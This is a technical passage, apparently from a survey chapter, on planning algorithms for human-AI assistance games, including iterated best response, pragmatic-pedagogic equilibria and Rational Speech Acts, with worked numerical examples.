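For larger kitchens they adapted two approximate planners. One was point-based value iteration, which computes the best plan only at a selected set of beliefs (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011, *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*). Given an hour, the standard version found nothing of value with five ingredients, while the adapted version reached the maximum of 0.9025 with five, six and seven. With four recipes, the adapted version reached 0.68 and the standard one 0.45.

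The other planner was POMCP, which estimates the value of a plan by simulating many possible futures. In a kitchen with four ingredients and four recipes, the adapted version averaged 0.63 after 30,000 simulations, and the standard version averaged 0.43. The spreads were wide, at 0.22 and 0.18, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the run times. In a second task, where a person and a Mars rover collect rocks on a five-by-five grid, the standard version ran out of memory when the rover could take more than one step per turn. The adapted version solved the task in under two hours with two steps per turn for each player.

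These were substantial gains for 2018. One of the kitchens had about 10 billion states, although its rules were simple and the players had only a few actions.

### Waiting as a signal

The solutions also included behaviour that no one had programmed. In one kitchen, a sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, and a soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The assistant starts with meat, which both recipes need. A human who ignores the assistant then picks at random among the ingredients of their recipe, and if they pick meat or bread, they could want either dish. In the optimal pair, a human who wants soup makes tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing.

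The assistant can infer from a wait that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wants soup has no turn to spare. Two players can make four portions in two turns, and soup takes all four, whereas a sandwich leaves one turn free. In the kitchens compared, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the pair in which the human ignored the assistant failed up to half the time.

That comparison changes both players at once. Malik and colleagues also mixed the players in simulations with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the percentage of correct dishes.

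| Simulated human | Assistant expects a rational teacher | Assistant expects a noisy teacher | Assistant expects a rational human who ignores it | Assistant expects a noisy human who ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, rational | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Teaches, noisy | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Ignores assistant, rational | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Ignores assistant, noisy | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

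The human's behaviour made far more difference than the assistant's model of the human. When the human taught, an assistant that expected a rational human to ignore it did just as well as one from the optimal pair. The table supports Malik and colleagues' conclusion that teaching makes the team robust to human error, but it gives little reason to think the assistant has to expect teaching in order to benefit from it, at least in this kitchen.

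Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which 12 people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. One robot came from the optimal pair, and the other expected a human who ignored it. The participants knew which robot expected teaching. Each person played one game with each robot at two, three, four and five recipes. The robots did about equally well with two, three and four recipes, but the one from the optimal pair did significantly better with five. Across all the games, its advantage was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The result for five recipes rests on only 12 games per robot, and Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

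### The pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* had taken a related approach a year earlier, starting from a psychological model of teaching. In that model, a teacher picks examples that will lead the learner to the right conclusion, and the learner interprets them knowing that the teacher picked them for this purpose. "Pedagogic" refers to the teacher's choice and "pragmatic" to the learner's interpretation. The paper applies this model to assistance games with one change: the human wants to complete the task and teaches only because a well-informed assistant is more useful.

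The human sees the assistant's action before choosing their own. Three relations then have to hold together:

- The human follows a Boltzmann policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).
- The assistant updates its belief using that policy, b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) b(θ).
- The value Q is the immediate reward plus the expected later value, which depends on the assistant's new belief b′.

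So Q depends on b′, b′ depends on πᴴ, and πᴴ depends on Q. A solution is a fixed point, meaning a set of values, policies and beliefs that satisfies all three relations at once. This single consistency condition replaces the endless series of beliefs about beliefs. The planner works backwards through time and finds a fixed point at each step.

The building game illustrates the condition, although there the human moves first. Take β = 1 and suppose that the assistant always answers with "side". A human then starts with "side" with probability 0.88 if the goal is A and 0.12 if it is B. Seeing "side" raises the assistant's belief in A from 0.2 to 0.65, so answering with "side" is right. Now suppose instead that the assistant answers "side" with "top" and "top" with "side". The human's two actions are then worth the same under either goal, so the human picks at random. The assistant's belief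 in A stays at 0.2, and answering "side" with "top" is right. Both assistant policies are therefore fixed points. This shows that a noisy human does not guarantee a unique solution, though below β = 0.69 only the second fixed point remains.

In the paper's main example, a human in a kitchen wants soup, but the assistant initially believes they want salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, while soup needs the assistant to purée the tomatoes. On the second turn the human waits. An assistant that expects to be ignored does not infer the goal from this, and the dish fails. The pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup. The human takes the same actions in both cases, so the whole gain here comes from how the assistant interprets them. What waiting implies depends on what a person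 with the other goal would have done, which is why it pointed to the sandwich in the other kitchen and points to soup in this one.

With four recipes and no initial bias, the pairs prepared the right dish at these rates:

| Human's reliability | Human ignores assistant, assistant expects this | Pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
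| fully rational | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large when the human is fairly reliable. At β = 1 it nearly disappears, and neither pair does much better than a random guess among four recipes. The simulated human also behaves exactly as the assistant's model assumes, so the equilibrium can achieve 97 per cent with people who follow it, but the rate may be much lower with people who don't.

### The plans that remain

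The modified update removes the exponential growth in the number of goals, but the number of conditional plans still grows extremely fast with the length of the game. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) gives the general formula, which is doubly exponential in the number of steps. With four human actions, four assistant actions and three steps, a plan needs one first action, a second action for each of the four things the human might have done, and a third for each of the 16 possible pairs of human actions. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 nodes with four options each, or 4²¹ (about 4.4 trillion) plans before pruning. A fourth step increases the number of nodes to 85 and the number of plans to about 10⁵¹.

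Value iteration does not have to list them all, because it prunes useless plans as it goes. If n plans survive one round, the next round produces |Aᴿ| · n^|Aᴴ| new ones. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) derives this count for POMDPs in general. In this example there are 1,024 two-step plans. If all of them survive, the third step produces 4.4 trillion plans, but if only ten survive, it produces 40,000. The running time therefore depends heavily on how many plans survive, which is hard to know in advance.

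The exponent in that formula is the number of human actions, so the planner's computation still grows exponentially with that number, though no longer with the number of goals. This fits with the hardness proof for a single exchange, which applies to games with both many goals and many human actions.

Point-based planning avoids most of the growth by keeping at most one plan for each selected belief. Pineau and colleagues used it on problems with around a thousand states, ten times more than traditional methods could handle. It performs much better than its error bound guarantees. Malik and colleagues proved that the error of their version is at most (R_max − R_min) · ε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest selected one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires ε = 0.00025. For two goals, this takes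 about 4,000 evenly spaced beliefs, and the number grows exponentially as goals are added.

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends the underlying idea to teams in which each player knows everything that the player below knows. An assistance game is such a team, with the human above the assistant. The planner chooses for the least informed player first and then moves up, so it never has to search over all the players' decision rules together. On a two-player grid problem with 30 steps, one planning update took 0.61 seconds, compared with 1,329 seconds for the best general method. The time bound falls from doubly exponential to exponential in the length of the game.

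In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still described this kind of planning as intractable while the assistant is running. Their judgement carries some weight because Fernández Fisac also co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 papers. A designer who solves the game in advance has to fix the goals and actions before anyone uses the assistant.

### Agreeing on an equilibrium

The step that makes the modified update fast assumes that the human knows how the assistant will respond to every action and chooses accordingly. A real person has to guess these responses, and faster computation would not change that. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* assumes that people estimate the assistant's belief from its behaviour, and treats their mistakes as noise in the Boltzmann policy. But a person who never thinks about the assistant's belief makes the same mistake every time, which random noise models poorly.

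People would also have to settle on the same equilibrium as the assistant. In the 2017 paper's example, a human asks for a blue or a red object by pressing a blue or a red button. Using each button to ask for the object of the same colour is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Either earns the full reward if both players follow it, but if they follow different ones, the human always gets the wrong object. With five buttons and five objects, there are 120 ways to give each object its own button. If each player picked one of these at random, the human would get the right object only one time in five, no better than if the assistant ignored the buttons.

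Arbitrary codes are less of a danger when signalling uses up time or effort that the task needs. The person who wants soup has no turn to spare, which helps to establish that waiting means wanting a sandwich. But more than one workable code may remain. With two turns, a person who wants a sandwich could make bread instead of waiting, and the team would do equally well as long as anyone who wanted soup made tomatoes.

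Having a single optimal pair in the building game doesn't help either, because a person may be following a different equilibrium. If they place their block at the side whatever the goal, and the assistant plays its half of the optimal pair, the team earns 0.4. The team would earn 1.6 if both players followed the weaker equilibrium and 2 if both played the optimal pair.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that finding an optimal pair of policies is not the same as solving the game in practice. Computing both policies together assumes that someone can program the human as well as the robot. They call this clearly infeasible, though they think the computation might help in training people to teach better. The 2017 paper instead suggests relying on focal points, solutions that people converge on because they stand out, like matching a blue button to a blue object. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac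 use the way a person would act if they ignored the assistant as their focal point, and let each player respond to the other from there.

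## Iterated best response and what each round costs

Iterated best response begins with a guess about how the human acts, and then the two players improve their policies in turn:

1. Choose a starting policy for the human. The usual choice is H0, a human who ignores the assistant.
2. Compute R1, the assistant's best response to H0.
3. Compute H2, the human's best response to R1.
4. Compute R3, the assistant's best response to H2, and continue until neither player can gain by changing.

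The designer then deploys the last assistant computed. This method avoids searching over pairs of policies, because each planning step holds one player's policy fixed and computes the other's.

### Why the score cannot fall

Since both players earn the same reward, no step can make the pair worse:

J(H0, R1) ≤ J(H2, R1) ≤ J(H2, R3) ≤ …

A best response scores at least as much as the old policy, because the player whose turn it is could always keep that policy. If the players change policy only when they strictly gain, the score rises with every change, so no pair of policies can recur. A finite game has finitely many pairs of deterministic policies, so the process must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. This argument depends on the players sharing a reward. In matching pennies, where one player wins what the other loses, the same procedure cycles forever.

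Nair, Tambe and colleagues introduced the method for Dec-POMDPs in 2003, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, as Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP). *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) describes the result as a local optimum. Neither player can improve the score by changing policy alone, but the two might by changing together.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify the approximation with their result that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the state, the goal and the assistant's belief. A method that considers only such policies therefore doesn't exclude that pair, though it may still fail to find it.

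The guarantee covers only exact best responses. If the human in the optimal pair of the building game switches to a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, the score drops from 2 to 1.76. The guarantee also doesn't cover the quality of the final equilibrium. In the one-round games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, computing both best responses is quick, taking at most 200 look-ups with ten goals and four actions per player. If the process always reached the optimal pair in a modest number of rounds, it would be the efficient algorithm that their hardness proof rules out unless P = NP. So if P and NP differ, as is usually assumed, the process must stop before reaching the optimal pair in some games or need an enormous number of rounds.

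### The price of one round

In a longer game, each best response is a planning problem. H0 takes the least computation, because a human who ignores the assistant needs to consider only the state and the goal. For example, 100 world states and 10 goals give 1,000 combinations.

H2 also has to consider what the assistant believes, since the assistant's next action depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as a planning problem whose state combines the world state, the goal and the assistant's belief. The human can see or compute all three, but the number of possible beliefs makes the problem hard. If a planner rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible beliefs over two goals but 92,378 over ten. With ten goals, the 1,000 combinations of world state and goal therefore become about 92 million states.

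The planner has to cover every goal, including the ones this human doesn't have, because the assistant needs the whole policy to interpret an action. Laidlaw and colleagues count around ten goals or fewer in earlier work on assistance games, and about 10⁴⁰⁰ in their own Minecraft game, which is too many to compute a separate plan for each.

The human's policy determines the observation probabilities in the assistant's POMDP, so the planner has to build and solve a new POMDP whenever that policy changes. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) describes the general JESP loop this way, with a new best-response model built on each player's turn.

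Each new robot policy also adds a belief to track. H2 acts on what R1 would believe, so R3 has to track R1's belief to predict the human and its own to choose an action. H4 has to track both, and R5 needs a third. With two goals and 11 possible values for each belief, one belief gives 11 combinations, two give 121 and three give 1,331. All these beliefs come from the same history of actions, so many combinations may never occur, but the planner has to compute which ones do.

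A designer can instead let both policies depend on a single belief, as in the approximation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have in mind. The score is then no longer automatically guaranteed to rise. If the assistant's rule is "place the block at the side when the belief in A is above one half", a new model of the human changes which actions lead to that belief. The assistant's behaviour therefore changes even though its rule does not, and the human's best response was computed for the old behaviour.

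Another way to limit the computation is to give each player a small, fixed memory. *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (2023) represents a policy as a finite-state controller, a small machine with a few internal nodes, each of which specifies an action and which node comes next. The planner then works with combinations of the world state, the partner's current node and the player's own latest observation. Leaving the observation aside, 100 world states and 20 nodes make 2,000 combinations, however long the game lasts. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) also limits what players remember, and reports memory use that grows linearly with the length of the game instead of exponentially. However, the best policy with a small memory may be worse than the best policy overall.

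### When the players don't know each other's beliefs

So far the human could compute the assistant's belief exactly, which requires knowing the assistant's prior and its model of people. The user of an email assistant may know neither. The user then needs a probability distribution over what the assistant might believe, and to predict the user, the assistant needs a distribution over the user's possible distributions.

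Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi developed a general model for this, the interactive POMDP, in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011). A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 agent it is facing, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on. To predict one candidate agent at the level below, the planner has to solve that candidate's own planning problem, which contains a full set of candidates for the next level down. With M candidates at each level, planning at depth l therefore requires solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs.

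| Depth | One known model per level | 10 candidates per level | 500 candidates per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 500 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 125 million |

An assistance game whose players know each other's models belongs in the column with one model per level. Each level adds only one planning problem, though the problems get larger with depth as the beliefs accumulate.

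In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) measured the effect of depth in a small puzzle. Two agents face two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. An agent can open a door or listen for growls, which correctly indicate the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. It may also hear a creak when the other agent opens a door. With each belief represented by 500 random samples, one belief update took 0.148 seconds at level 1 and 2 minutes 23 seconds at level 2, nearly a thousand times as long. A modern computer would be much faster than their 1.7-gigahertz Pentium, but the ratio would still be a problem. Level 2 also needed considerably more samples than level 1 for similar accuracy.

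Iterated best response is slow to compute because of the nested beliefs, not the nested reasoning as such. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) starts with agents that can all see the full state, so they need no beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the running time grows only linearly with the depth of reasoning. This result doesn't carry over directly to an assistance game, where the assistant can't see the goal and the human acts partly to change the assistant's beliefs.

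### Paperclips and staples in full

The office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is small enough to work through to the end by hand. The human makes two items, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that a paperclip is worth θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a staple is worth 1 − θ.

H0 makes two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each only at θ = 0.5. If R1 sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 on average, and 50 of each item are worth 50, so R1 makes staples. The human's two staples are worth another 1.5 on average, for a total of 69.

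H2 knows how R1 will respond. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. One of each is better if θ is above 41/92 and, by the same calculation for paperclips, below 51/92. The gain is 5 at θ = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends of this interval, so the average gain is

½ × 5 × 10/92 ≈ 0.27,

and the expected reward rises to 69.27.

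The assistant now responds to the human's new policy. If the human makes two staples, θ is below 41/92, so making staples is an even better choice than before. If the human makes one of each, the average θ is still 0.5, and making 50 of each gives an expected reward of 50, compared with 45 for making 90 of one kind. R3 is therefore the same as R1, and the process stops after the human has changed policy once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this as the optimal equilibrium. Even an assistant that knew θ from the start would raise the expected reward by only about 0.006.

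Other starting points can lead to the same result. In another version of the example, the human starts by making one of each item whenever θ is in the middle third of its range. With the assistant's best response, the pair earns 68.11, and the human's next response raises this to 69.27. A human who always makes one of each tells the assistant nothing. If the assistant then makes 50 of each whatever it sees, the pair earns 51. The human's best response to such an assistant is to behave like H0, since the human can influence only their own two items. The pair's earnings then rise to 69 and finally to 69.27.

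But a human who starts with the code reversed stays with it. If they make two paperclips when they want staples and two staples when they want paperclips, the assistant learns the code and makes 90 staples after seeing two paperclips. A human who wants staples then does better to continue, because switching to the natural code would bring 90 paperclips. The process ends at an equilibrium worth 68.28. The loss is only about 1 in 69 because the human's own items are a small part of the total.

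### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a best response in a task too large for exact calculation. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then starts from a random cell and collects reward alone. The reward at each cell is a weighted sum of three or ten features, each strongest at a particular point. Both players know these points, but only the human knows the weights.

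The robot assumes that the human is demonstrating good behaviour with some noise. To find a better demonstration than H0's, the simulated human works out the total amount of each feature that the robot would expect to see from somebody with the true weights. It then looks for a path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) lists the feature totals along the path, φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to match them. In one example with two good areas, the instructive human visited both, while H0 went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other.

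They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001): how much reward the robot later missed, how closely its estimate matched the true reward, and how closely the behaviour implied by that estimate matched the behaviour implied by the true reward. None of these measures includes the reward the human gives up while demonstrating. For the last two measures, the advantage was larger with three features than with ten.

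A follow-up varied how reliable the robot expected the human to be, and the robot missed the least reward at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different weights may produce the same path, so the human has no way to distinguish between them.

The experiment supports one step of the process, from H0 to an approximate H2. It involved no people and did not compute R3, so it gives no evidence that further rounds would help.

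### A stall at 1.6

The building game shows how the process can fail at the first step. If the goal is B, which needs one block at the side and one on top, H0 sees nothing to choose between the two placements and picks at random. If the goal is A, H0 always places the block at the side. After seeing "side", R1's belief in A is therefore

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3.

This is below one half, so R1 responds to "side" with "top". It responds to "top" with "side", which is better under either goal. The pair earns 1.6.

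The human now responds to R1. With goal A, either choice leads to one correct and one wrong placement, for a total of 0, and with goal B, either choice earns 2. The human is indifferent under both goals, so every human policy is a best response to R1, and the next step depends entirely on how the planner breaks ties.

| How the planner breaks the human's ties | Assistant's next response | Score |
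|---|---|---|
| keep H0 | opposite of human | 1.6 |
| pick at random under both goals | opposite of human | 1.6 |
| side for A, side for B | "top" after "side"; any reply to "top" | 1.6 |
| top for A, side for B | opposite of human | 1.6 |
| top for A, top for B | "side" after "top"; any reply to "side" | 1.6 |
| side for A, top for B | always side | **2.0** |

Under the usual stopping rule, players change strategy only if they strictly gain, so the process keeps H0 and ends at 1.6. The process can also get past 1.6 through the row "top for A, top for B". In that row the assistant never sees a block at the side, so all its replies to one are equally good. If the planner happens to choose "side" as that reply, the assistant always places its block at the side, and the human's next response raises the score to 2.

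Random tie-breaking helps only if it produces an informative policy. Let p be the probability that a human with goal A starts with "side", and q the probability for goal B. The assistant changes its reply to "side" only if q is below p/4. If the planner draws p and q independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, this happens one time in eight. With a new draw every round, the players would eventually leave 1.6, but about 26 per cent of the time they would still be there after ten rounds.

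Whether iterated best response finds the optimal pair from the same H0 also depends on the prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that in this game R1 goes wrong only when the prior in A is below one third. With a prior of 0.4, R1's belief after "side" is 0.57, so it always places its block at the side. H0 and R1 then earn 1.4, and the human's best response raises the score to the optimal 2.

Ties also cause trouble in the coverage game from the hardness proof. In the example with six goals and two signals, suppose the assistant answers the first signal with the reply that serves goals 1 to 4 and the second with the reply that serves goals 1, 2 and 5. Together these replies serve five goals. A human with goal 1 or 2 does equally well with either signal, and a human with goal 6 gets nothing from either. If the human uses the first signal for goals 1 and 2, nothing changes. If the human uses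 the second signal for goals 1 and 2 and the first for goal 6, the assistant's best response to the first signal is the reply that serves goals 3, 4 and 6, and the team then serves all six goals. Of the eight ways to assign goals 1, 2 and 6 to signals, only this one is certain to lead to that result.

### Silence as an equilibrium

The starting model is even less useful when signals carry no reward of their own. An example is the earlier game with two buttons and a red and a blue object, changed so that the human can also choose to do nothing. The human is equally likely to want either object. The team gets a reward of 1 for the right object and 0 for the wrong one, so it gets 1 if the buttons have agreed meanings.

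If the human never presses a button and the assistant always hands over the red object, the team earns 0.5. This is an equilibrium because the human gains nothing by pressing a button that the assistant ignores, and the assistant gains nothing by planning for a press that never comes.

Starting from H0 doesn't lead away from it, because a human who ignores the assistant has no reason to prefer any button. H0 therefore acts the same way for both goals, and R1 learns nothing. In the office-supplies game, a human who ignored the assistant would still make more of the item they valued, so the assistant could learn from that choice.

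Only tie-breaking can start a code here. If the planner always takes the first reply on its list, R1 hands over the red object whatever the human signals, so the signals remain useless. If the planner tosses a coin once for each of the three possible signals, R1's policy includes both replies with probability 3/4. When it does, the human can exploit the difference, and the score rises to 1. If pressing a button carries a penalty of 0.01, the human strictly prefers silence as long as the assistant ignores the buttons, so only the assistant's choice of reply can start the code.

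Committing permanently to random choices would not help. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, review Barton Lipman's theorem that in signalling games with a shared reward, every equilibrium in which players randomise has an equally good counterpart without randomness. At an equilibrium, a player can randomise only between options that earn the same reward, because otherwise they would drop the worse ones. A designer can therefore restrict the search to deterministic policies, but when several policies tie, the planner's choice among them may still determine the result of the next round.

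Linguists meet the same problem when they model how people understand each other. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) points out that iterated best response is very sensitive to its starting policy and that its convergence "remains poorly understood". The paper instead makes the starting point part of the objective. Each player maximises the usual reward minus a penalty for departing from a default policy, here the normal meaning of the words. The penalty favours using "blue" for the bluer of two colours over an equally efficient code that uses it for the other.

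A default of this kind would rule out the reversed code for paperclips if H0 were the default and the penalty were large enough. It would not necessarily fix the stall in the building game. If the penalty applies only to the human's policy and the assistant still responds exactly, the human's options remain tied on reward, the penalty settles the tie in favour of H0, and the pair stays at 1.6. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac break the ties by having H2 anticipate an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes.

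## Literal and pragmatic models that stop after a few levels

A designer can stop iterated best response before it reaches an equilibrium. The first step gives R1, a robot that interprets people as if they ignored it. Two levels further is R3, which interprets people as if they had R1 in mind. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call R1 the literal robot and R3 the pedagogic robot, though most authors call R3 pragmatic.

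### One inference and no recursion

Most inverse reinforcement learning uses the literal model. The designer computes how H0 would act for each goal once, and the assistant then only has to apply Bayes' rule to each action it sees. H0 depends only on the task, so the designer can use the same model for someone who has never met the assistant or doesn't know that it is learning.

Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that knows the pavement is allowed and has to learn from a demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed and both routes are equally good, a literal human takes either with equal probability. If the grass is forbidden, the human keeps to the pavement. If the robot expects a literal human, starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement, its belief that the grass is forbidden rises to 2/3. A human who wanted to teach the robot would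 always cross the grass when it was allowed, so a robot that expects teaching would take the pavement as proof that the grass is forbidden.

The stronger conclusion is right only if the human is teaching. Milli and Dragan argue that a designer who doesn't know whether the human is teaching is safer assuming a literal human, because mistaking a teaching human for a literal one leads to smaller losses than the reverse.

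The argument for going further is that many people do teach. After the pilot study with two cooking robots, many of the participants told Malik and colleagues that they had behaved similarly with both. One said she had chosen ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either robot. H0 is a poor model of such a person even when her robot is literal.

### Three layers of speaker and listener

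Linguists and psychologists use a chain of the same kind to explain how listeners understand more than a speaker's words literally mean. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced this model, called Rational Speech Acts (RSA), in 2012. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three formulas. It starts from a literal listener, L0, who knows only which words are true of which things:

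L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here s is what the speaker may have in mind, u is the utterance, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true of s and 0 if it isn't. A speaker, S1, chooses words by their effect on this listener:

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α [log L0(s | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the effort of saying u, and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance, as β does in a Boltzmann policy. A pragmatic listener, L1, then applies Bayes' rule to the speaker:

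L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S1(u | s)

Scontras and colleagues work through an example with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Each object is equally likely to be the target, all words take the same effort, and α is 1. A literal listener who hears "blue" assigns probability 0.5 to the blue square and 0.5 to the blue circle.

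A speaker who means the blue circle can say "blue", which gives the literal listener a 50 per cent chance of picking the right object, or "circle", which makes the listener certain. The speaker therefore says "circle" twice as often as "blue", with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so each has probability 1/2. When the pragmatic listener hears "blue", the probability of the blue square is

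(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6,

and that of the blue circle is 0.4. The listener has in effect reasoned that someone who meant the circle would probably have said so.

The inference is stronger when the speaker is more reliable. At α = 4, the blue square's probability is 0.89. The prior also matters. If the listener initially gives the blue circle a probability of 0.7 and each square 0.15, then at α = 1 the circle remains the better guess after "blue", at 0.76. The literal meaning alone would give it 0.82.

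Adding more layers changes little in this example. At α = 1, the second pragmatic listener assigns the blue square a probability of 0.64 and the third assigns it 0.65, and no number of further layers raises it above 2/3. The first pragmatic step therefore accounts for 60 per cent of the maximum gain from recursion.

More layers can even make communication worse. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that each step of the recursion raises (or at least does not lower) the quantity

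G = H(U | M) + α · E[V],

where E[V] is the expected utility and H(U | M) is the entropy of the speaker's choices, a measure of how random they are for a given meaning. A step can raise G by making the speaker more random, at the expense of being understood. In one of their simulations, where words fitted objects to different degrees, further rounds raised the expected utility at α = 1.2 and lowered it at α = 0.9.

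### From words to actions

An assistant watching its user is in a similar position to a listener, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* points out. The levels correspond as follows.

| Assistance game | Rational Speech Acts |
|---|---|
| H0, human who ignores the assistant | the dictionary meanings of the words |
| R1, assistant who assumes H0 | literal listener, L0 |
| H2, human who anticipates R1 | speaker, S1 |
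| R3, assistant who assumes H2 | pragmatic listener, L1 |

Authors number the levels differently. Milli and Dragan write H0, R0, H1 and R1 for the same four levels. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) counts speakers and listeners in one sequence, so its pragmatic listener is L2.

The match is only approximate at the bottom of the chain, because a dictionary records only whether a word fits an object, while H0 also gives the frequency of each action. In the building game, a block at the side fits both goals, so a listener who checked only for fit would keep the belief in goal A at 0.2. R1 raises it to 1/3, because H0 starts there twice as often with goal A as with goal B. This makes no difference in the three-object example, because exactly two words are true of each object, so the literal listener's beliefs are the same as if the speaker had chosen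 one of the two at random.

A larger difference is the speaker's goal, which in RSA is to be understood. Milli and Dragan describe one version of H2 with this goal, which chooses each demonstration with probability proportional to the belief it gives R1 in the true goal. This is the RSA speaker with α = 1 and no costs. In their experiments, the human instead receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus whenever the robot's belief in the true goal rises. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's H2 gets no such bonus and informs the assistant only when this leads to a better reply.

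Speakers also have to plan ahead when a conversation takes several turns. *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (Khani, Goodman and Liang, 2018) combined RSA levels with planning and tested the result on a game in which two players look for one object on a grid of six. One player sees a letter on each object and the other sees a digit. They take turns sending messages of at most two words until one clicks on an object.

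Khani and colleagues tested how well the model predicted people's moves in games collected from 168 pairs of players. Removing the pragmatic level lowered the average log-likelihood of each move by 0.21, so the model gave people's actual choices about 19 per cent less probability. Planning one turn ahead instead of two lowered the log-likelihood by 0.05. They did not try to compute an optimal strategy, because they expected it to look very unlike human communication. They compared only zero and one pragmatic levels, so the result supports including one level but doesn't show whether a second would help.

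### A ceiling on what R1 can learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a limit on literal inference that no assumption about the human's reliability can remove. Suppose there are two goals, and that a human who ignores the assistant has k equally good actions under the true goal and m under the other. The assistant sees an action that belongs to both sets. If b is its prior belief in the true goal, then its new belief approaches

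m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

as the assumed rationality of the human goes to infinity. This is below 1 however rational the human is. When k and m are equal, the action teaches the assistant nothing. In the grass example k is 1, m is 2 and b is 1/2, which gives the 2/3 calculated above.

The building game has the same k and m, since only "side" suits goal A and both placements suit goal B. The ceiling after "side" is therefore

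2b / (1 + b),

which is 1/3 at the prior of 0.2. Whenever the prior is below 1/3, the ceiling is below one half, the belief that R1 needs before it will answer "side" with "side".

A person who wants A then cannot get it, because R1 does the opposite of whatever they do and the team builds the shape for goal B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this behaviour incorrigible in the short term, meaning nothing the person does can correct it.

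With more than two goals, the ceiling depends on how many equally good actions each goal allows. For each goal that fits the observed action, the assistant divides the prior by that goal's number of equally good actions, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, three goals might have priors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and allow one, two and four equally good actions respectively. If the observed action suits all three, the assistant's belief in the first goal becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.4, which is twice its prior but still below 0.5.

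### Why the naive assistant has to make mistakes

To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compute R3 through the same chain as iterated best response, except that H0, R1 and H2 follow Boltzmann policies. R3 still always gives its best reply. R1 has rationality βᴿ and H2 has rationality βᴴ. H2 values each action by its average reward over R1's likely replies.

They value the rest of the task as in QMDP, by assuming that both players will know the goal after this time step. R3 is the assistant that interacts with the real person, and the other three exist only in its calculations.

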